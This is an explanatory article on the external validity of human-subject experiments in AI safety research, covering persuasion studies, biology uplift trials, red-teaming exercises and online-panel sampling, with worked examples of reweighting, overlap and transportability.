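# External validity of human-subject experiments in AI safety research

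## The experiments and what external validity means

External validity, a term from social science methodology, is the extent to which a causal effect found in one study holds for other people, settings, treatments, outcomes and times. It matters in AI safety because much of the research consists of experiments on people. Researchers pay volunteers to argue politics with a chatbot, attempt laboratory work with its help, trick it into misbehaving or weigh its advice. They then draw conclusions about other people, such as the voting public, AI users worldwide, or criminals and terrorists. Methodologists call the people a study draws conclusions about the target population, whether or not any of them took part. Participants are mostly students, volunteers and members of online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to do paid studies through a company such as Prolific or Mechanical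 Turk.

How much that mismatch matters depends on what the participants did and what the researchers compared.

### Four kinds of study

A persuasion experiment measures how far a message or a conversation changes what people think or do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments on Prolific members in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about British politics, chatted with a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no such conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end. Governments and AI companies want these numbers to judge how much a propagandist could achieve with a chatbot, and by what means. Hackenburg and colleagues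 found, for example, that extra training and well-chosen prompts increased persuasion more than using a bigger model or personal details about the listener.

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with AI and without it. The tasks considered here are mostly relevant to misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and one group also had the leading chatbots of the day. On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference well within chance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) concede in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name "uplift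 trial" is a little unfortunate, since some of these trials find no uplift. Developers and governments use such trials when they decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

A red-teaming exercise is an organised attempt by people to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted behaviour. In the autumn of 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran one with a pilot programme of NIST, the American standards institute. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that 457 people enrolled, and that they tried to get as many rule-breaking outputs as they could from three language models. Such an exercise produces a collection of failures, which developers use to decide what to fix.

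Red-teaming usually has no control group, so there is no treatment effect to generalize. Paskov and colleagues note that the method often lacks the structure needed for a reliable causal estimate. It also has no standard form. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found participants ranging from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives from prize money to appeals to help make AI safe. An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), concluded that a team's make-up can affect what it produces. External validity in red-teaming is therefore about whether other people, with other reasons for trying, would have found the same faults.

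Trust and reliance experiments study how people use an AI system's advice. Participants typically make a series of judgements, such as whether a medical scan shows a tumour, with suggestions from a system that is sometimes wrong. Researchers vary how the advice is presented, for example by adding an explanation or a confidence figure, and compare the groups. Some researchers ask participants how much they trust the system. Others measure reliance, which means acting on the system's output. The informative cases are those in which a person follows bad advice or rejects good advice. The results help designers choose between interfaces, and are also evidence about whether requiring a human to check the output protects people.

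### What random assignment secures

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so experimenters randomly assign people to receive the treatment or to join a control group, which serves as a substitute. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in every trait, including those nobody measured, so the treatment probably caused any later difference between them. The mean difference that the treatment causes is called the average treatment effect.

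In a hypothetical study, a thousand members of a British online panel each talk to a chatbot for seven minutes. For 500 of them, chosen at random, the chatbot argues for a higher tax on flights. For the other 500, it chats about gardening. Everyone then rates their support for the tax on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 58 in the first group and 50 in the second, an effect of 8 points.

Suppose that 600 of the thousand participants have a university degree. Random assignment puts about 300 graduates in each group, so education can't explain the 8-point difference. But each group is still about 60% graduates, whatever the share in Britain. Random assignment determined only which conversation each person had, not who joined the panel, who was online when the study opened, or who thought the fee was worth seven minutes of their time.

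That would require random selection, which means drawing participants by lot from the target population. Shadish and his co-authors recommend random selection wherever it is feasible, but observe that it seldom is and that few experiments combine random selection from a broad population with random assignment. Nearly all experiments instead use a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach. Paskov and colleagues found the same practice in the 16 uplift studies they discussed with the people who ran them.

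### Three kinds of validity

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957. He and Thomas Cook later separated out construct validity, and the 2002 book with William Shadish redrew the boundaries once more. (Its authors call themselves "modestly dismayed" at how many meanings the labels have acquired, some of them their own work.)

Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that the treatment caused the difference observed among its own participants. Random assignment largely secures this by making the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if people drop out. If opponents of the flight tax in the treated group quit halfway through, those who remain will favor the tax more on average than the original 500 did. This was a minor concern for Hackenburg and colleagues, who lost between 1.7% and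 3.5% of participants after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. Their main results held when they re-ran the analysis with each dropout's earlier opinion filled in.

Construct validity is the extent to which the task, the treatment and the measure represent what the study claims to be about. In a persuasion study, one question is whether a mark on a scale, made a minute after the chat ends, measures persuasion, partly because some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly. In an uplift trial, the equivalent question is whether growing cells and copying DNA amount to the dangerous capability that worries people.

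External validity is about whether the causal relationship holds elsewhere. It is easily confused with construct validity. The flight-tax chat involved a single model. Whether "AI persuasion" is an accurate label for that treatment is a question of construct validity, while whether a different model would also have moved people by 8 points is a question of external validity.

A study can do well on one kind of validity and badly on another. Shadish and colleagues describe Endostatin, a cancer drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other respected groups couldn't reproduce the effect, even with drug shipped from Boston, until they travelled there and learned how to store it, handle it and inject it at the right depth and angle. The effect was real, but it depended on conditions that the original team had not fully understood. According to the book, most causes depend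 on such conditions, so a result from one place always leaves open whether the effect will occur in another.

Social scientists know this but rarely discuss it in detail. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 journals and found that about 65% touched on external validity, but very few discussed it separately.

### Five ways to leave the study behind

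Shadish and his colleagues divide an experiment into people, treatments, outcomes and settings, and occasionally treat time as a separate feature because it applies to all four. Findley and colleagues always include time, and add the mechanism by which the treatment works. People, treatments, outcomes, settings and time are enough to analyze the flight-tax study.

The result might not hold for people unlike the participants, who are all British, can type comfortably, and answer surveys for money. The 8-point effect might be smaller among pensioners who would never join a survey panel, larger among people who have rarely used a chatbot, and quite different in Brazil.

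Psychologists argued loudly about this after Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, coined the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. Such narrow samples are a problem because, as the review found, people in different societies often respond differently, even on tasks as basic as judging the length of two lines in an optical illusion. WEIRD subjects were frequently at the extreme end of the range. Henrich and colleagues still expected human beings to have a great deal in common, but argued that testing a single unusual group can't show which findings are shared. The same limit applies to a British panel, which is also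 a WEIRD sample.

The treatment was seven minutes with one model, under one set of instructions, about one tax. The measured effect may differ with another model, or with a leaflet instead of a chatbot. The participants were also paid to attend to a message they might otherwise never have seen, a design researchers call forced exposure. Some studies force exposure more than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) required participants to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average participants stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes, which suggests that they found the conversations somewhat interesting. Still, they had come for a paid survey, and the same researchers say it remains unclear how many people would sustain such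 a conversation outside one.

Rating support on a 100-point scale takes little commitment, signing a petition takes a little more, and changing a vote takes more still. An effect on one of these outcomes may not appear in the others. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) partly addresses this problem by tying each of eight political issues to a real British petition and its sponsoring organisation, so that it studies what people do as well as what they think.

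The experiment took place in a browser tab, where nobody argued against the chatbot. In a real campaign over a flight tax, airlines would buy advertisements against it, newspapers would take sides, and relatives would share their opinions. The eight-point gain could disappear amid these competing views, or it could last if the chatbot had given people a good reply to the airlines.

Time raises two problems. The first is how long the effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. The second is that conditions change after the experiment. By next year a newer model will have replaced the chatbot, the public will have had another year's practice with chatbots, and the flight tax may have become a party slogan. Findley and colleagues point out that the target population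 of any inference lies in the future, so even a perfect random sample of Britain would not show that the result will still hold.

These changes can also interact. The 8-point effect might hold for older people and for a three-minute chat, but vanish when older people have the three-minute chat. No experiment can test every combination. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, concludes that a single study is evidence about one specific configuration and should not be treated as evidence about AI in general. That may be too strict for some purposes. Shadish and colleagues argue that the variations to worry about most are those that reverse an effect's direction. A government deciding whether to act on AI persuasion can probably accept an 8-point effect turning out to be 5 points, but it would need to know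 if the chatbot moved a large part of the public in the opposite direction.

### Panels and users, volunteers and attackers

Two gaps between participants and target populations come up again and again in AI safety research, and they differ in kind.

One inference is from a panel to ordinary users. Panel members are part of the public, though not a representative part. Findley and colleagues use the word "generalizability" for this kind of inference, where the sample belongs to the population in question. Researchers can measure the panel's age, education or experience with AI and compare the results with national figures.

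The other gap is between volunteers and threat actors, meaning people or groups that would use AI to cause serious harm. Seven of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed dealt in some way with misuse by such people. Researchers can't recruit threat actors, so they recruit stand-ins, who were mostly undergraduates in the trial that Hong and colleagues ran. As far as anyone knows, no one in these samples belongs to the target population. Applying a result to a population outside the one sampled is called transportability. Applying a British result to Kenya also involves transportability, but a researcher who doubts that the result holds there can repeat the study in Kenya.

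Campbell advised judging by similarity, which Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, an online textbook, describes as a gradient. The more the new people, places and times resemble those in the study, the safer the inference, though it never becomes certain. This works for panels and the public because researchers can examine both groups. No one has surveyed bioterrorists, so generalizing to them depends more on explaining why AI helped the volunteers, or failed to, and on whether the same reasons would apply to someone with more money, more time or a stronger motive.

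## When an average effect carries over from one population to another

An experiment on an online panel can give the right average effect for the public even if the panel's members differ from the public in age, education and politics. Apart from chance error, the estimate will be wrong only if people who join the panel respond to the treatment more strongly or more weakly, on average, than people who don't.

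When the two are related, the error can be large. According to *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026), earlier research found that it can exceed the bias from flaws within the trial.

### The covariance formula

Each person in the target population has a chance p of joining the study. The treatment would also have some effect t on them, such as the number of points by which a chatbot would raise their support for a flight tax. The population's average effect is E[t], where E denotes the average over the whole population.

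People with a high p turn up in the sample more often, so the sample average counts each person's effect in proportion to p. In a large sample it comes to E[pt] / E[p]. The error is therefore:

sample effect − population effect
= E[pt] / E[p] − E[t]
= (E[pt] − E[p] × E[t]) / E[p]
= Cov(p, t) / E[p]

The last line uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The covariance is positive if the treatment tends to have larger effects on people who are more likely to join, and negative if it tends to have smaller effects on them. It is zero if everyone has the same chance of joining, or if the treatment affects everyone equally. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) derives the same result for survey experiments.

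Suppose a chatbot moves heavy AI users by 12 points and everyone else by 4. Heavy users are 20% of the population, so the population average is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 points. They are 60% of the experiment's panel, so the panel average is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 points.

That mix would arise if 6% of heavy users and 1% of the others joined the panel. The average chance of joining is then 0.02, and E[pt] is 0.2 × 0.06 × 12 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.176. Subtracting 0.02 × 5.6 leaves a covariance of 0.064. Dividing that by 0.02 gives 3.2, the difference between 8.8 and 5.6.

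The number of participants appears nowhere in the formula. A panel of 100,000 people with the same mix would also give 8.8, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong answer. People's opinions before the experiment don't appear either. A panel full of people who already like the flight tax gives the right effect as long as the chatbot moves them as far as it would move anyone else. (That could fail on a 100-point scale, where someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise.)

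The relationship can also be negative, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found when it tried to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers. Experienced open-source developers submitted their own tasks, and METR allowed or forbade AI on each at random. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The people and tasks with the most to gain were therefore the likeliest to be missing. METR's raw estimates were a time saving of 18% among returning developers and 4% among new ones, neither clearly different from zero, and it considers them probably too low. (It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

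*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. Adjusting for the missing developers and tasks, using assumptions that deliberately favoured high speedups, raised the overall estimate to 20%.

### Reweighting, and what it leaves uncorrected

A researcher who knows that heavy users are 20% of the population and 60% of the panel can correct for this by weighting the participants. Each participant's weight is the average chance of joining divided by that person's own chance. Here that equals the group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel, so a heavy user gets a weight of one-third and anyone else a weight of 2. The weighted average is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4, which is 5.6 again.

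Reweighting works here because heavy users on the panel respond like heavy users elsewhere, and so do people who are not heavy users. Now suppose that the people in this second group who join panels are unusual, and the chatbot moves them by 6 points on average, while the average for the whole group in the population is still 4. The panel gives 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6. Reweighting lowers this to 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, but the correct population average is still 5.6.

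Curiosity about AI could produce this pattern. Perhaps the chatbot moves half of the others, who are curious, by 8 points and doesn't move the incurious half. If the curious are three times as likely to join, they make up three-quarters of the others on the panel, whose average effect is then 6 points instead of 4. The covariance formula gives this 2-point error when applied within the group. Because the group is 80% of the population, the final estimate is 1.6 points too high. A researcher who had measured curiosity, and knew how common it was in the population, could have weighted three groups instead of two and recovered the correct average of 5.6.

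Nothing in the weighted data would reveal the mistake. Heavy users now count for 20% of the sample, as they should, and the estimate has moved in the right direction. Miratrix and colleagues warn that if only susceptible people join a study, the population estimate will be too high and the measured traits may not show it. A long list of weighting variables is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Age and region are easy to weight on because censuses record them, but curiosity about AI, which censuses don't record, is more likely to affect both who joins an AI study and who responds to a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to specify whether their target population is new to AI or experienced with it, which partly addresses the problem.

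Researchers can at least work out how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change their conclusion, using tools developed in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026). Suppose that a regulator would act on any effect above 5 points. If the 12-point effect for heavy users is right, the population average stays above 5 unless the true effect among the others is below 3.25, little more than half of what the panel recorded for them. Judging whether the effect could be that low still requires guessing about people who didn't take part, but the guess now concerns a specific threshold.

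Weighting also makes estimates noisier, because a few people with large weights can dominate the result. Miratrix and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted estimates in 92 analyses of political survey experiments run through the polling firm YouGov. The weights raised the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in an estimate, by 32% on average, about as much as discarding 40% of the participants would have. Weighting did not systematically shift the estimates, but it reduced the number of statistically significant results from 65 to 52. The researchers conclude that unweighted results are often good enough to establish that an effect exists, and that weights matter more when the exact size of the effect is important. They limit this advice to samples from firms that recruit broadly and supply weights, and regard conclusions about a population from looser convenience samples,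 such as those from Mechanical Turk, as "rather tenuous".

### People with no chance of joining

Every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of taking part in the study, a requirement statisticians call "overlap". As a person's chance of joining approaches zero, the weight needed to represent people like them grows without limit. If the chance is zero, the sample contains nobody to weight. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, stresses that neither later adjustment nor more data on the participants can make up for a lack of overlap.

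Her example is a programme in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults who had applied for help with training or starting a business. Within the experiment, a grant led to 337 more hours of vocational training. Weighting the participants to resemble the rest of northern Uganda in age, gender, education and possessions reduced the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had submitted an application that passed a screening. Even if the researchers had measured initiative perfectly, weighting could not make the sample represent people who would never have applied, because the experiment included none of them.

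The resulting error equals the share of the population left out times the difference in average effect between the people represented and the people omitted. Suppose that 5.6 points is correct for the 90% of the public who might conceivably join a panel, and that the chatbot wouldn't move the other 10% at all. The true average is then 5.04, which is close enough for most purposes. If the chatbot instead annoyed the other 10% and lowered their support by 20 points, the true average would be 3.04. In safety research, threat actors are the extreme case of an omitted group.

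Huang also explains why an estimate from a narrow sample can seem more robust than it is. The effect varies little among similar people, so reweighting the sample hardly changes the estimate. But the effect still varies across the population, and a narrower sample leaves more of that variation among people it doesn't represent.

A trial can also miss a group by chance. If 1% of a population responds to AI assistance in some exceptional way, and a trial draws 77 people at random for one arm (about half the size of the biology trial that Hong and colleagues ran), the chance that the arm includes nobody from that 1% is 0.99^77, or 46%. With two arms of 77, fewer than three trials in ten would have even one such person in each arm, and one person per arm is too few to estimate an effect. A sample needs 299 random draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group.

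### Generalizing the size of an effect, or only its direction

Weights deal with differences between people. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) also covers treatments, outcomes and contexts, and states what must be true for the size of an effect to carry over. For people, as in the curiosity example, joining the study must be unrelated to the size of the effect among those who are alike on the measured traits. For treatments, the version in the study must have the same average effect as the version of interest, and a similar condition applies to outcomes. For contexts, any influence of place and time must come through features that the researcher has measured. If the flight-tax chatbot has a different effect in Kenya because fewer people there fly, adjusting for flying habits solves the problem only if nothing else about Kenya changes how people respond.

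The adjustment also requires variation within the experiment. Egami and Hartman give the example of a campaign to raise turnout, tested in a Florida district that one party is sure to win. Researchers can't learn from that test how the campaign's effect differs in close contests. An experiment across the whole state would include both safe and competitive districts, and a researcher could then reweight them to match another state, provided that no other difference between the states changed the effect.

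Researchers can estimate the effect in the target population in three ways. The first, weighting, requires a correct model of who joins the experiment. The second predicts the effect for each member of the target population, which requires a correct model of how outcomes depend on people's traits, with and without the treatment. The third combines the two, and Egami and Hartman generally prefer it because in large samples it gives the right answer if either model is correct. All three fail if the data leave out traits that matter. No general method can correct afterward for treatments and outcomes that differ from the real ones, so the advice is to make them as realistic as possible from the start.

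Egami and Hartman applied these methods to a field experiment in Miami, in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people. Adjusting for age, sex, race, ideology, religiosity and party, they estimated the effect for all adults in Florida and found it similar to the original, though more uncertain. They add that the adjustment would be unsound if an unmeasured trait, such as interest in politics, affected both who took part and how much the conversation changed their attitudes.

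When these conditions are too demanding, a researcher can just ask whether the effect would have the same direction in the target population. To do this, the researcher deliberately varies the people, messages, outcomes or places and estimates the effect in each version. The researcher assumes that the effect in the target population lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study, so if all of those are positive, the target effect is positive too. The researcher doesn't need to know anyone's chance of joining the study, but does need to know enough to choose some cases where the effect should be weaker than in the target population and some where it should be stronger.

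Requiring every version to succeed is strict, since one may fail by chance. Egami and Hartman therefore test how many of the effects are positive. Each version has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no positive effect. To test whether at least r of K effects are positive, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the r-th by K − r + 1. If the result is lower than the one for a smaller r, the researcher uses the higher result. With p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, the results for r = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this is evidence for at least one positive effect but not for at least two.

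Egami and Hartman tried the test on four survey experiments from the United States and Denmark about how voters assign credit and blame for the economy. Among opposition supporters, 11 of 12 estimates passed in the predicted direction. Among government supporters, 8 of 12 did, and most of the failures were in Denmark. They suggest that the conclusion might extend to Germany, which resembles Denmark in some respects and the United States in others. The conclusion would be harder to defend for a country unlike both, even if every test had succeeded.

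### Why the populations differ

In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They aim to state the assumptions that would justify applying an experimental result to a population where nobody has run the experiment.

Their simplest case is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment works the same way at each age in both cities, the answer is

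P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every age z.

P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York, and do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x instead of letting people choose it. The formula averages the results for each age group in Los Angeles, weighting each group by its share of New York's population, which is the same arithmetic as reweighting.

Reweighting is less simple when z is a stand-in for age, such as language skill. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers learn languages younger. The skill scores would differ, but the treatment would have the same average effect in both cities, so reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the scores differ because the ages differ, some adjustment is necessary. When age is unmeasured, we can't tell from the data which is the case. The same problem arises with a survey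 item on whether people use AI "often". British and Kenyan answers might differ because people's habits differ, or only because people have different ideas of what counts as often.

Researchers can't reweight by a variable that the treatment changes in the same way they would reweight by age. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, this variable is a biological marker that a drug alters and that in turn affects a disease. For a chatbot, it might be the length of the conversation, since a more interesting argument keeps people talking. The correct weights then depend on how long people in the new population would talk once they had the chatbot.

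Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. A researcher who leaves a variable unmarked is assuming that its causes work the same way in both. The result carries over if the rules of their causal algebra let the researcher rewrite the target effect so that the marked differences appear only in quantities that can be observed in the new population without an experiment. If every variable is marked, the original experiment doesn't help. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure that determines whether the result carries over for any such diagram.

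Researchers can't use the procedure to check whether the diagram is right. Weighting requires knowing which traits matter and how common they are, and a test of direction requires a credible range. Transport requires an account of why the populations differ, which Pearl and Bareinboim admit is more than an ordinary causal diagram requires. For AI persuasion or uplift, researchers would have to know a good deal about how the effect arises, much of which is still under study.

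### Several different samples or one large one

A larger sample reduces chance variation, while a more varied one can show whether the effect depends on who takes part. Suppose support for the flight tax has a standard deviation of 25 points and a researcher can afford 10,000 participants. An experiment on one panel, with 5,000 people in each arm, would estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.5 points. In the curiosity example, that estimate would also be 4 points too high, a bias eight times the standard error.

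The same money might instead buy four experiments of 2,500 people each: one on the panel, one on light users of AI recruited by telephone, one on pensioners, and one on people who had previously refused to join panels. (Hard-to-reach people usually cost more, so the actual samples would be smaller.) Each experiment would have a standard error of 1 point, small enough to tell an effect of 12 points from one of 4 or zero. The average of the four results wouldn't necessarily equal the population effect, but the results would show whether the effect varies with willingness to take part, which the single panel could not. Varied samples are better when effects plausibly differ a lot between people and the reasons for joining are poorly understood, while one large sample is better when effects are nearly uniform or the sample is drawn at random from the target population.

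A representative sample may not be the best choice for a very small study. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) models a pilot trial that leads to a larger trial only if its result is statistically significant. The best pilot sample resembles the target population when the budget is large, but is a single group of similar people when the budget is very small, because spreading a few participants across groups with weaker effects can make a real effect too hard to detect. The choice of group depends on how large an effect the researcher expects there, how well the group predicts the effect in the target population, and how much recruitment costs.

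Li and colleagues say they don't recommend significance tests for such decisions. Their result is about choosing what to study further, and a pilot designed this way gives a poor estimate of the population's average effect. A team with money for 60 participants might sensibly test a new chatbot only on the people it expects to be most persuadable. If the chatbot persuades them, the team needs to include other people in the next trial.

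## Who takes part, and how panels compare with national samples

Persuasion researchers mostly recruit through online panels, while uplift researchers more often recruit through universities, partner organisations and local advertisements. Criticisms of panel recruitment therefore don't apply to the whole field. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the difference.

Four of the six studies concern persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots argue about British politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set chatbots against debating champions, professional fundraisers and ordinary people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people's choices about public policy, investments and food supplements.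 *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades less when people know its purpose. The other two studies are uplift trials. One is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The other, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave people with little biology experience hard problems to solve at a computer, with or without language models.

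| Study | Type | Recruited from | Participants | Pay and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Persuasion | Prolific | 76,977 adults in the UK | Fixed fee after two exchanges |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Persuasion | Prolific | 6,923 people, on British policies or a charity donation | About £12 an hour; fluent English; had to pass an engagement check |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Persuasion | Crowd-working platforms | 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK, 2,762 in India | Bonuses that participants could keep or give up during the tasks |
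| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Persuasion | Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and party | 1,500 adults in the UK | At least two exchanges with the chatbot |
| Hong and colleagues | Uplift | Universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events near Boston | 153 adults in the US | Hourly pay and a completion bonus; sufficient English; at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
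| Zhang and colleagues | Uplift | Mostly in-person staff for the written tasks | 57 self-reported biology novices | Mostly hourly pay for the written tasks; Python needed for the coding tasks |

The persuasion studies recruit from similar sources. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Five recruited on Prolific, one on Mechanical Turk and one on Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents. Prolific supplied 12,061 of the 17,422 participants. If Prolific members are easier to persuade than other people, pooling these studies won't remove the bias.

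Some participants also take part repeatedly. In the three attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, an average of about four each. By the fourth, a participant has had far more practice than most voters at being persuaded by strangers. The chatbots' advantage over human persuaders also appeared in participants' first sessions, so practice can't explain it.

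Uplift trials select people differently. Hong and colleagues needed people who could spend four hours in a laboratory every weekday for eight weeks of summer, and 81% of participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences or related fields, so many of these "novices" were new to laboratory work but not to biology. Some novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, which few members of the public have. Uplift trials are also usually much smaller than persuasion experiments, with a median of 110 participants among the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed.

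In research on explainable AI, which overlaps with work on trust and reliance, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023). Most of the studies gave no reason for their sample size, and most drew conclusions about more people than their samples could support. Studies with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples. In a later review, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), they found that most such studies sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general.

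### How panel members differ from the public

Panel companies find members through banner advertisements and referrals, or wait for people to sign up. In *The Price of Convenience*, an essay on political surveys, Jost (2026) warns that the resulting samples differ from the public in ways that demographic weighting can't fully correct.

The differences vary from panel to panel, so a researcher can't assume that a bias found on one applies to another. Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012), in *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, found that American workers on Mechanical Turk were younger and more liberal than the public. Jost cites research in which panel members were more conservative and less open to new experiences than people interviewed face to face, but notes that other comparisons disagree. Low openness would be surprising in people who are supposedly drawn to studies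 of new technology.

Experience with surveys has clearer effects. People who regularly answer questionnaires for money learn to do it with little effort, for instance by choosing the midpoint or giving the same answer to every item. Jost reports that giving the same answer throughout is more common in convenience panels than in panels recruited at random, and that such habits tend to grow with time on the panel. Experienced members also recognise the standard attention checks. If a tenth of participants answer without regard to what they have read, an 8-point effect will be measured as 7.2 points. Answers written by AI can distort results in a similar way. Careless answers can also inflate an estimate. Jost cites surveys that overstated American support for political violence partly because of inattentive respondents.

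AI use is probably the most important trait for these experiments, but there is little evidence on how panels compare with the public on it. A good comparison would ask panel members and a random national sample the same questions about AI in the same month. The persuasion studies in the table that match or weight their samples do so by sex, age, education or party. Panel members might well use AI more than the public does, since they already earn money by doing short written tasks online, but that is a guess. The closest measurements come from online security research and cover knowledge and experience of the internet.

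### What a "representative" sample matches

Researchers often set quotas to make a panel sample look more like the country. They choose a target number for each kind of person and stop recruiting that kind when they reach it. Suppose they need 40 women over 65 who vote Conservative. The 40 they recruit will all belong to the panel, have noticed the study, and have been willing to chat with a campaign's bot that afternoon. A random sample of such women would include many who had never heard of Prolific.

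Researchers sometimes call a quota sample "representative". Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) use "UK-representative" for the 132 Prolific members who served as their ordinary human persuaders. The label can be accurate for the traits that have quotas, but the sample may still differ from the country in political interest, experience of surveys or use of AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) describe their participants as a convenience sample and report that weights for age, sex and education barely changed the results. Imbalances in those three traits are therefore unlikely to be distorting the estimates, but the weights may not account for other differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. A retired teacher on Prolific, for example, may respond differently from one who would never join.

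*How Well Do My Results Generalize?* (Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek, 2019) compared answers to questions about online security and privacy from 480 people on Mechanical Turk, 428 members of a web panel matched to the census, and 3,000 Americans in a random telephone survey. The Mechanical Turk sample came closer to the national figures than the census-matched panel did on knowledge, experiences and sources of advice. The Mechanical Turk sample was a good match for people under 50 and for those with some college education. Demographic weighting did not remove the remaining differences, and the researchers suspected that both online groups had more internet experience than other people of the same age and education.

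Three years later, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022) repeated the comparison in *Replication: How Well Do My Results Generalize Now?* They surveyed 800 people on Mechanical Turk and two groups of 800 on Prolific, one balanced by gender and one using Prolific's "representative" option. They compared the answers with a random national survey of 4,272 people by the Pew Research Center. Mechanical Turk answers had fallen in quality and no longer matched the national survey well. Prolific members generally resembled the public in their perceptions and experiences, but not in their knowledge of security and privacy. This is encouraging for persuasion researchers who use Prolific and ask about opinions. It is less encouraging for studies that depend on AI literacy (skill in getting useful output from AI systems and judging whether it is right), which is probably closer to knowledge of online security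 than to any opinion.

### Why effects often match when averages don't

These security surveys compared levels, such as the share of people who can answer a question correctly, whereas an experiment measures a difference between conditions. Panel members may know more about security than the public does and still gain just as much from a short lesson, in which case an experiment on the panel gives the correct effect for the public.

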